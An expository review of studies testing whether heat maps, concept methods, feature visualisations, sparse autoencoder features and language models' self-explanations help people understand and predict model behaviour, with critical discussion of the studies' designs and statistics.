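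The comparison with heat maps also has weaknesses. Fel and colleagues reused Colin and colleagues' results for heat maps and for no explanation, so those groups were recruited separately from the new ones, with slightly different entry requirements. The new groups had only 22 to 32 people each. The abstract describes the improvement in two of the tests as significant, but the paper reports no significance test for it. Chance differences in who was recruited probably can't explain the 12-point lead over Grad-CAM for huskies, but they could easily explain the small lead for leaves.

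A separate experiment with 73 volunteers tested whether splitting a concept makes it clearer. Volunteers looked at five crops and picked out the one that came from a different concept. People outside machine learning were right 61.1% of the time with the original concepts and 67.0% with sub-concepts, a significant improvement. Experts' improvement from 70.2% to 74.8% was not significant. When volunteers chose which of the two groups a crop fitted better, about three-quarters of the answers favoured the sub-concept. These results show that the groups of crops look coherent to people, but not that seeing them helps people predict what the network will do.

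### Choosing between heat maps

Researchers also use scores other than deletion and insertion to choose heat maps. Many papers report localisation metrics, which compare a map with a human-drawn box. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared these metrics with how well people used the maps.

In their main study, 320 online participants saw a photograph with a network's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the network's confidence. Others saw a map from a separate program that finds the most prominent object in any picture. Still others saw the three training images of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the photograph.

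One half of the study used photographs from all of ImageNet, and the other used only photographs of dogs, whose breed participants had to judge. A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third had wrong labels because the researchers had slightly altered the pixels to fool the network.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
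|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown similar images did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM. For dogs, they did significantly worse than people given no explanation, as did people shown extremal perturbation. The network often confused breeds that look almost identical, so pictures of the wrong breed could seem to confirm a wrong label. This happened mainly with the altered images. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown similar images were right 82.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for a simple rule that accepted the network's label whenever its confidence was high enough.

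The researchers then took 150 correctly labelled images from each half. For each heat map, they compared three localisation scores, including the pointing game, with people's accuracy on that image. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. For dogs, and for extremal perturbation on either set, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often made the right decision even when the heat map missed the object almost completely.

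This is good evidence against choosing a heat map by its overlap with a human-drawn box, but it covers only part of the task. All the images in this comparison had correct labels, so the correlations cannot show whether well-placed maps help people reject wrong labels, which is when an explanation would be most valuable. As few as two people saw some combinations of image and explanation, so the averages for these are noisy, which would weaken any correlation. The comparison also did not include faithfulness metrics, so the evidence against those comes from Colin and colleagues.

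*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) used user ratings, tasks and functional metrics in a single study to compare LIME, Grad-CAM and another gradient-based method, guided backpropagation. Its 166 participants each saw only one kind of map. Which map came out best depended on the kind of measure, so a team that relied on one measure could choose a method that does worse on another. Part of the problem may be that researchers want different things from a heat map. According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, by Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, there is still no consensus on what these maps are for.

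Researchers still test new heat maps with ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision looked at maps from three versions of a classifier, two of which had extra training meant to produce better maps. They rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. Neither rating required a prediction, so the ratings measure perceived understanding. A systematic review of experiments with people, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found that other kinds of explanation usually did better than heat maps. It also found that maps designed for a specific application did better than standard ones, which gives some reason to keep improving the maps.

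### When people can judge the picture themselves

People usually know what is in a photograph, so they may do well in these experiments without using the explanations. This is a serious problem for the ImageNet results of Nguyen and colleagues. About half of ImageNet's classes are man-made things, many of them everyday objects, so participants can often reject a wrong label just by looking at the photograph. They did about as well with the map of the most prominent object, which contained no information about the network, as with Grad-CAM.

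Heat maps did not help participants with dog breeds either, although most were not dog experts and could not rely on their own eyesight to judge the pictures. This suggests that people's ability to judge pictures for themselves was not hiding a benefit of heat maps. People need some knowledge of their own to recognise a mistake, as Chen and colleagues argued about AI-assisted decisions, and highlighting part of a dog's body does not provide that knowledge.

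Prediction tests can deal with the objection more directly. In the husky and fox tests, the network was wrong on half of the images, as in the study by Hase and Bansal, so recognizing the animal correctly cannot explain the 82.5% for Grad-CAM or the 94.5% for CRAFT.

The leaf test had no such protection, because Colin and colleagues expected online workers to know little about botany. Yet people without explanations predicted 70.1% of the outputs after five examples, and may have been learning to tell the two families apart. A heat map that highlights veins could help them learn this faster without teaching them anything specific to the network. If the network is usually right, people who have learned about leaves will give mostly the same answers as people who have learned about the network. This makes the leaf results weaker evidence that heat maps explain models.

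### Cues that nobody suspects

When a test is about bias, balancing right and wrong outputs can lead participants to suspect a problem. Participants in the husky test saw many wrong labels, so anyone who could tell a husky from a wolf had a reason to look for some other cue behind the labels. An engineer who checks a biased network may get no such warning, because a network that relies on snow is right about every wolf that stands in snow. The husky results show that heat maps and concepts help people explain mistakes they can see, but are weaker evidence that either would alert someone to an unsuspected cue.

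People who do not suspect a problem may accept any map that looks sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor the relationship between images and labels in its training data. They compare these maps to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without a trained model. An outline of a wolf could reassure an engineer that the network was using the animal to classify the image, even if it was using only the snow.

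An experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV, suggests that people have trouble telling from heat maps which concepts matter to a model. Fifty online workers looked at images with heat maps and judged which of two concepts mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues also found that people who used heat maps to look for faults in models relied heavily on the predicted labels instead.

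CRAFT avoids one of these problems because its concepts reflect what the network has learned. When Fel and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, the concepts changed drastically and came to depend mostly on colour. People might also notice a group of snowy crops labelled "wolf" more easily than a coloured patch behind the animal. To test this, researchers could show people a biased network that is right on every image they see, without mentioning bias, and record how many notice the snow.

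## Pictures that explain single neurons

CRAFT finds the concepts that a network uses for a whole class of images. Many researchers start with a single unit of the network and ask what it detects. In the networks they have studied most, a unit is a channel, which checks every position in a picture for the same pattern. Its activation is its average response over those positions. If people knew what each unit detects, they might eventually work out how the units combine to classify an image.

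Feature visualisation tries to show this with an artificial picture. The software starts with random noise and uses the gradient of the unit's activation to adjust the pixels so that the activation rises:

new image = old image + step size × gradient of the unit's activation

The procedure adjusts a picture repeatedly, often thousands of times, until it activates the unit very strongly. Without constraints, this produces noisy pictures, so researchers add some that favour smoother or more natural-looking ones. People then look at the result and try to tell what the unit detects.

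Supporters expected artificial pictures to be more precise than photographs. A unit that detects feathers responds strongly to photographs of birds, which also show beaks, claws and sky, whereas an optimised picture should show little except feathers. Critics replied that the added constraints might produce pictures that make the unit's behaviour look more meaningful than it is, and that researchers tend to publish the clearest examples.

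### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, addressed this dispute with a prediction test. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that had the opposite effect. These pictures were either feature visualisations or ImageNet photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate the unit. The units came from GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1.

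The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% with photographs. They also answered almost four seconds faster and felt more confident with photographs. Without either kind of image, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who chose correctly 72% of the time with feature visualisations and 91% with photographs. Experts and lay participants did not differ significantly. The results also did not change significantly for units that the inventors of the method had picked as especially clear.

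Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a simple baseline, but people learned more from them than from feature visualisations, even though a researcher can find such photographs by sorting a dataset. If the study had compared feature visualisations only with no pictures, the gain of about 32 percentage points would have looked like strong support for the method.

One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images, and that supporters of artificial pictures had claimed these would reveal a unit's preferences more precisely. This is a good defence, but the test was also as easy as possible, with one photograph from each extreme of the unit's activation. A participant could match the general look of the pictures without knowing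 which detail activated the unit.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could identify that detail by asking them to predict the effect of an intervention. Participants saw a photograph that strongly activated a unit, and two copies of it, each with a square patch in a different place. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other left it as high as possible. Participants chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more.

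The main experiment had 250 online participants, 50 in each of five groups. One group saw feature visualisations, one saw photographs, one saw a mixture of the two, and one saw neither. The fifth saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch.

| Pictures shown to explain the unit | Choosing the activating photograph (2020) | Choosing the less harmful patch (2021) |
|---|---|---|
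| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

All four kinds of picture helped significantly, but none did better than the others. People without any pictures were right 60% of the time, probably because they could guess that a patch over the main object would matter more. Simply choosing the copy with the main object visible was right 63% of the time. Feature visualisations improved accuracy by about seven points over having no pictures, although a comparison with random guessing would have put the gain at 17 points.

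Two of the researchers took the test in every condition and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness cannot explain the low scores. The square patch may explain some of them, since its size was fixed and it might cover only part of the relevant feature. People also tended to do better when the two patches had very different effects. Still, artificial pictures were supposed to isolate what causes a unit to respond, and there was no sign of this advantage in the experiment.

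### Are larger networks easier to understand?

The same researchers then used the photograph test to compare networks. They had reason to expect larger networks to be easier to understand, because with more units, each one might not have to respond to several unrelated things. They also had reason to expect this of networks trained on more images, which tend to make decisions more like people's.

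In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They picked 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

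With photographs as the explanation, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Few of the differences between networks were significant, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people's scores did not rise with it. Feature visualisations again helped less than photographs for every network where the researchers compared the two. The study was designed to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones.

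A score of 80% also exaggerates how well people understood the units. For two networks, the researchers repeated the test using photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the most extreme ones. These photographs still activated the unit more than almost all others did, but people's accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualisations it fell nearly to chance. Participants had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most without learning much about how it responds to other images.

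### A program that takes the human test

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would have cost about $25,000. The researchers therefore published the human answers so others could develop an automated measure. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already proposed a computed index of interpretability and compared it with human judgements.

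Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced the Machine Interpretability Score, which comes from a program that takes the photograph test. The program uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that its developers fitted to human judgements of which pictures look alike. Call the strongly activating test photograph q⁺ and the other one q⁻. Let s(q, E⁺) be the average similarity of a test photograph to the pictures that activate the unit strongly, and s(q, E⁻) its average similarity to those that do the opposite. The program calculates

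D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

and converts D into a probability of choosing correctly, which is 0.5 when D is zero and approaches 1 as D grows. The score is the average of this probability over 20 versions of the test.

Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.50 to the strongly activating pictures and 0.30 to the others, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.40. Then D = 0.20 − (−0.05) = 0.25. If the conversion is 1 / (1 + exp(−D / 0.16)), the probability is 0.83. (The paper describes 0.16 as a multiplier of D, but no score could then exceed about 0.65, and many of the published ones are above 0.9.)

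The researchers chose the 0.16 using only 5% of the units that people had judged. Across all of those units, the program's scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.80. Each human score came from about 30 answers, and the resulting noise would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The average scores for whole networks correlated at 0.98.

Zimmermann and colleagues also used the program to predict new answers. In each of two networks, they selected the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people to take the test. People did best on the units the program had rated easiest, worst on those it had rated hardest, and in between on randomly chosen units. This is much stronger evidence than the correlations alone, which came from existing answers.

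The researchers could then score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5, which suggests that the human study had missed a modest decline. Wider layers had higher scores, which fits the idea that a network with more units can give each feature its own.

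### Training networks to get a high score

Zimmermann and colleagues hope others will find a version of the score that can be used to train networks to be easier to understand. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* also offers computed measures for improving networks, and compares them with people's judgements in user studies. But a measure that works on existing units may stop working once networks are trained to score well on it. In the human data, the units people could predict tended to be those that respond most strongly to similar-looking images, but the networks tested had not been trained to produce high scores.

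Such a network could, for instance, make a unit respond most strongly to a very consistent set of images while using its weaker activations for something unrelated. The usual score would not change, because it uses only the most extreme photographs. People's accuracy on a unit with extreme photographs was already a poor guide to how far accuracy would fall with less extreme ones. A network could also exploit differences between DreamSim and human perception, but only by changing which photographs activate a unit, because the test photographs are real and training cannot alter them.

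A high score can also be correct but unhelpful. When the researchers scored a ResNet-50 network throughout its training, the average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. They hypothesize that the network first learned simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaced them with more complex ones. People may understand a detector for blue, but a network that kept only such detectors would classify images badly.

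The experiment with the easiest units is the best existing evidence that the score can remain reliable under some optimisation. Choosing the top 42 units from thousands is a mild form of optimisation, and people still found those units easy. Training would optimise the score much more strongly, so researchers who use it as a goal would need to test the resulting units on new participants. Those tests should include less extreme photographs, and the researchers could also score the units with a similarity measure not used in training.

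### Human tests of sparse autoencoder features

If one unit responds to several unrelated things, no single picture can explain it. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to look for features that each correspond to one idea. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how these networks turn a model's dense activity into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then rebuild the original activity from that list. For example, a sparse autoencoder might convert 768 numbers into 7,680 features, with at most 38 active for any one patch of an image.

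Studies of sparse autoencoders usually check how interpretable the features are without using human participants. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, the language model GPT-4o rated 100 features from each method, and people only checked its ratings. Zimmermann and colleagues applied their own automated score to two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic improvement over the network's original units. They describe this analysis as exploratory.

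Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested such features directly on people in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They first checked the photograph test for a flaw, since participants might pass by working out what a unit does not respond to. They replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carried almost no information about the unit. People should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for another network, ViT-B/32.

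In 2023, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 had scored 80%. Subtracting these new baselines reverses their order, with ResNet-50 at 23 points and ViT-B/32 at about 26. The Machine Interpretability Score has the same weakness, because D can be rearranged as

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The second bracket does not involve the strongly activating pictures. In the earlier example it equals 0.10, which alone is enough to produce a score of 0.65. The score predicted human accuracy well partly because it was modeled on a test that people could also pass by elimination.

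Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two photographs with two new tasks. Participants saw a feature visualisation made with MACO, a newer method from Fel's thesis, along with nine photographs that strongly activated the feature and heat maps of where it was active. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Clicking a spot with average activity scored 50, and clicking the most active spot scored 100. In the other task, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

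The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the six models had learned to classify labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images, with or without captions, and serve as a starting point for many tasks.

| Model | Training | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
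| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured by a language program. All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of matching size trained on labelled images, on both measures. People were most confident about DINOv2, although they located its features least accurately and described them least consistently, so confidence was again a poor guide to demonstrated understanding.

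The researchers conclude that a model's performance on visual tasks is unrelated to how interpretable its features are, but six models are too few to support this. Most of the correlations between interpretability and performance on classification and segmentation (dividing an image into its parts) were between −0.5 and −0.8, and a real relationship of that size could easily fail to reach significance with so few models. The automated comparison of 835 networks found a negative relationship, although it covered ordinary units and used the older test.

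Features that were active in small areas were easier to understand, with a correlation of 0.91 between this property and the click score. Some of that correlation could come from the method, because the researchers used the same kind of heat map to measure the active area and to score the clicks. But people also agreed more about the meaning of these features (a correlation of 0.82), and that measure did not use heat maps. DINOv3, whose training encourages localised features, did much better than DINOv2, so designers may be able to change this property.

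The study does not show how much sparse autoencoders help, because participants did not do the same tasks with the models' original units. It also had no group that clicked without seeing pictures of the feature. The click score corrects for clicking at random, but someone who always clicked on the main object might score above 50, just as people in the patch experiment beat chance without help.

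### What a feature does in the network

All of these tests are about what makes a unit or feature active. Even in the patch experiment, the intervention was to cover part of the image, and the measured effect was the unit's response. None of the tests required participants to predict how the network's output would change if the unit stopped working.

A person could recognise that a feature responds to snow without knowing how it affects the network's answer. The feature might make "wolf" more likely, make "husky" less likely, or have no effect because later layers don't use it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise notes that photographs that look alike may not show that a feature influences the model's behaviour. CRAFT tests for this influence by varying the strength of each concept, and researchers can do the same with a feature.

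Colin and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by training a simple classifier on each model's activity and selecting, for each of 559 photographs, the three features that contributed most to the classifier's answer. However, participants did not learn which answers the features supported and did not have to predict those answers.

A feature that people can name may also not match anything the model uses in its computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes tests in which researchers already know which variables a model should use to reach its answer. Its results cast doubt on whether sparse autoencoder features help find those variables.

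*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes measures that come closer to testing whether people understand a feature's role, including the gain in forward simulation and the gain in how often people fix the model's errors.

An experiment on the snow feature could show participants a photograph, the network's answer and the feature's activation, then ask what the network would answer with the feature switched off. One group would be given only photographs that activate the feature, a second would also be told which classes it supports, and a third would get no explanation. If the first group did no better than the third, pictures of what a feature detects would not be enough to teach people how it affects the network's answers.

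## Explanations that language models give of themselves

The explanation methods described so far require someone to run extra software on a model. A language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can also explain its own answers when a user asks. If the bank gave Ruth's application to a language model, the model could write out its reasoning before deciding, which researchers call chain of thought, or justify its decision afterwards, which they call a post-hoc explanation. Either way, Ruth would get an explanation in ordinary sentences and could ask questions about it.

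A language model's explanation of its own decision could satisfy a reader without describing what the model did. Language models learn to explain from texts in which people explain human decisions, and developers often train them further on people's ratings. People can judge whether an explanation is true of the world and makes logical sense, but they cannot see how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes explanations that convince readers from faithful ones, which accurately describe how the model reached its answer. If a model writes that it refused Ruth's application because of her income, she will expect it to approve the same application with her income raised to £45,000. She can find out whether it would only by submitting the changed application.

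### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* tests whether people can use a language model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a collection whose questions require several facts, and had them explain each answer. The two models then wrote ten follow-up questions per explanation that a reader should be able to answer from it. Human participants inferred what the explained model would answer, and the researchers compared these inferences with its actual answers.

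Researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork. The explanation made sense, but it would mislead a reader into expecting GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there. When the researchers asked whether it is, GPT-4 answered no.

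Precision measures how often readers' inferences are right:

precision = correct inferences / follow-up questions that the explanation helps to answer

Suppose there are three more follow-up questions, about pepperoni in Casablanca, bacon in Rabat, and whether Casablanca has an airport. The explanation has nothing to do with airports, so the airport question does not count. If GPT-4 answers the pepperoni and bacon questions as the reader expects, but not the pork belly question, precision is 2/3.

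Generality measures how varied the questions that count are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

If the three pairs have similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, generality is 0.4. An explanation that applied to food in many countries would score higher. Researchers need to measure both precision and generality, because an explanation can be precise about a few nearly identical questions or cover many different ones and be wrong about them. In the study, precision and generality were almost uncorrelated.

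On StrategyQA, where people made the inferences, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to a post, GPT-4 made the inferences instead, and precision ranged from 85% to 93%. Reasoning written before the answer had no clear advantage over a justification written afterwards.

Nobody made predictions without the explanations, so these percentages do not show how much the explanations contributed. The researchers did check that bad explanations would score lower. When they forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

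People also rated how plausible each explanation was, based on its factual correctness and logic. Among the four explanations of each question (two from each model), the correlation between these ratings and precision was only 0.012. The ratings were not random, since different raters' scores had a correlation of 0.388. The researchers warn that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the models easier to predict. However, each precision score was based on about six usable follow-up questions, and scores that noisy would correlate weakly with almost anything. A modest relationship is still possible, but the ratings were not useful for predicting which explanation would lead to correct inferences.

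### Summaries and medical advice

A reader can predict a yes-or-no answer exactly, but not the wording of a whole news summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore split each explanation into small pieces of information and asked which pieces would reappear in a summary. If GPT-4 Turbo explained that a summary should include the key event, a reader could expect its summary of an article about the Paris Olympics to mention the opening ceremony.

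GPT-4 Turbo wrote the explanations and the new inputs, and split the explanations into pieces. Human annotators checked whether the pieces applied to the new input and appeared in the new output, but did not write their own predictions.

| Task and type of explanation | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| News summary, reasoning first | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| News summary, justification afterwards | 0.89 | 0.49 |
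| Medical advice, reasoning first | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Medical advice, justification afterwards | 0.59 | 0.26 |

Explanations of medical advice applied to fewer cases and misled readers more often. An explanation based on three months of sneezing and nasal discharge applies only to patients with those symptoms, and the advice also depends on medical knowledge that the explanation may leave out. Mistakes in the procedure may also have lowered these scores, since GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations, compared with 96% of the explanations for summaries.

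The higher precision for news is also less impressive than it looks, because most people would expect any news summary to mention the key event even without an explanation. The study did not test how well users predicted summaries without explanations, so it cannot support the claim in its abstract that explanations helped them predict better.

### Small gains in accuracy and large gains in confidence

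Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. They recruited 28 university students as volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers. The study used 50 StrategyQA items, each with seven follow-up questions made in different ways. In the first phase, participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted whether GPT-4 would answer the follow-up yes or no, and wrote down their reason. In the second phase, they did the same but also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

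| Source of the follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Each type had 100 questions, so the overall gain of two percentage points amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Chance could produce a difference of that size, and so could practice, because the phase with explanations always came second. The explanations barely improved people's predictions, but they made people feel much better able to predict GPT-4, with average confidence rising from 3.21 to 4.38.

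Participants' written reasons show how an explanation could help or mislead them. They did well when a follow-up question depended on a criterion that GPT-4 had stated and then applied. In other cases, a convincing detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One participant reasoned that police officers would count as having a dangerous job because the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous occupations.

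Hong and Roth also had two language models make predictions, and the models' accuracy rose much more than people's did. It rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and by about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But these gains are not comparable with the human ones, because people had to choose yes or no every time, while the models could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer.

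Much of the judges' gain came from attempting more questions. For example, when GPT-3.5-turbo predicted answers to the follow-up questions written by GPT-4, it attempted 56.6% of them without GPT-4's reasoning and 91.4% with it. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%, but its overall score rose from 47.6% to 80.7%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall score would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain roughly half as large. Its yes-or-no predictions matched the human participants' only about 60% of the time.

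### How follow-up questions change the result

The follow-up questions affected people's accuracy far more than the explanations did, partly because participants could often succeed by assuming that GPT-4 would repeat its original answer. In the full set of questions, the answer changed for 35% to 40% of the follow-ups with added facts, a replaced term or a changed quantity word, so this assumption would be right at least 60% of the time on those. For the other types, the answer changed about half the time, so the assumption would do no better than guessing.

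An explanation may also omit information needed to answer a follow-up question. GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, because Oscars differ from pins in shape, weight and purpose, and the game would damage them. The follow-up question was what would happen if someone modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. That change removes some of the reasons GPT-4 gave, but a reader cannot tell whether the remaining reasons would be enough for GPT-4 to answer "no" again.

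Some follow-up questions test knowledge more than the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) criticises an example in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the model compares weights exactly as its explanation describes, a reader cannot predict its answer without knowing the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

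An explanation can therefore appear useful with one set of questions and useless with another. Researchers who report a gain need to give the accuracy without explanations for each type of question, and the accuracy of repeating the original answer. Ideally, the questions would also resemble those users will ask.

### Attributions put into words

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared language models' explanations of themselves with feature attributions, an older kind of explanation. The attributions were turned into sentences so that both kinds were text. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The study had no human participants and instead used another model, GPT-5-mini, to predict the small models' answers to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

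The attributions came from software that changes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. A fixed template then named the most influential sentence or word, or a language model rewrote the result more fluently. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
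| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Reasoning written before the answer helped most, and a quoted sentence helped more than a justification written after the answer. Designers would have chosen badly if they had considered only how natural the text sounded. Rewriting the attributions as fluent text removed most of their benefit, perhaps because the paraphrase lost details of the passage.

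The large advantage of reasoning over justification did not appear in the StrategyQA studies. This may be because reasoning about a passage often reveals its contents, which helps with any other question about it. In one example, GPT-5-mini read in the reasoning that the passage did not mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, and correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when that office was founded.

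### Newer models and real records

In these studies, people predicted the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, as are the three models in the comparison with attributions. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 more recent models. The newest, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. Each model chose between two answers, such as whether or not a patient has heart disease. Five language models, some of them among the 18, predicted these choices, so this study too had no human participants.

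The follow-up cases were real records that differed from the original in at most two features, except in a set of moral dilemmas, which had a different structure. This avoided strange questions written by a language model. The researchers also took account of how much room there was to improve:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The normalised gain is the share of errors that the explanations correct, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a normalised gain of 33%. Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% after normalisation. The average normalised gain was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. This variation is consistent with *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), which found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model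 and the dataset.

In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car could carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry straight on, and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

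Some wrong predictions are due to randomness in the model's answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same input, so a single wrong prediction is weak evidence against an explanation. Mayne and colleagues calculated that always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would give a normalised gain of 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so randomness cannot account for most of the shortfall.

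### Useful predictions from unfaithful explanations

Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. This is reasonable, but an explanation that does so may still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a language model rejects Ruth's application because her job title sounds junior, but explains that her income is too low. Junior titles and low pay usually go together, so the explanation would lead to correct predictions about most applicants. It would fail for someone with a senior title and low pay, and a test would reveal the problem only if it included such people.

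An explanation can also help predict a model's answers by giving information about the task. Hong and Roth had GPT-5-mini predict one model's answers using reasoning written by another. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Mistral's and Qwen's answers by 18.2 points on average, compared with about 20.3 for those models' own reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on learning how a particular model had reached its answer.

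Even an invented reason could predict a model's later outputs in a conversation, because the earlier explanation is still part of the model's input. When Limpijankit and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo its original explanation along with the new input, its output contained everything the explanation had led readers to expect. The explanation influences later outputs in this setting, so its ability to predict them does not show that it described how the model produced the first output.

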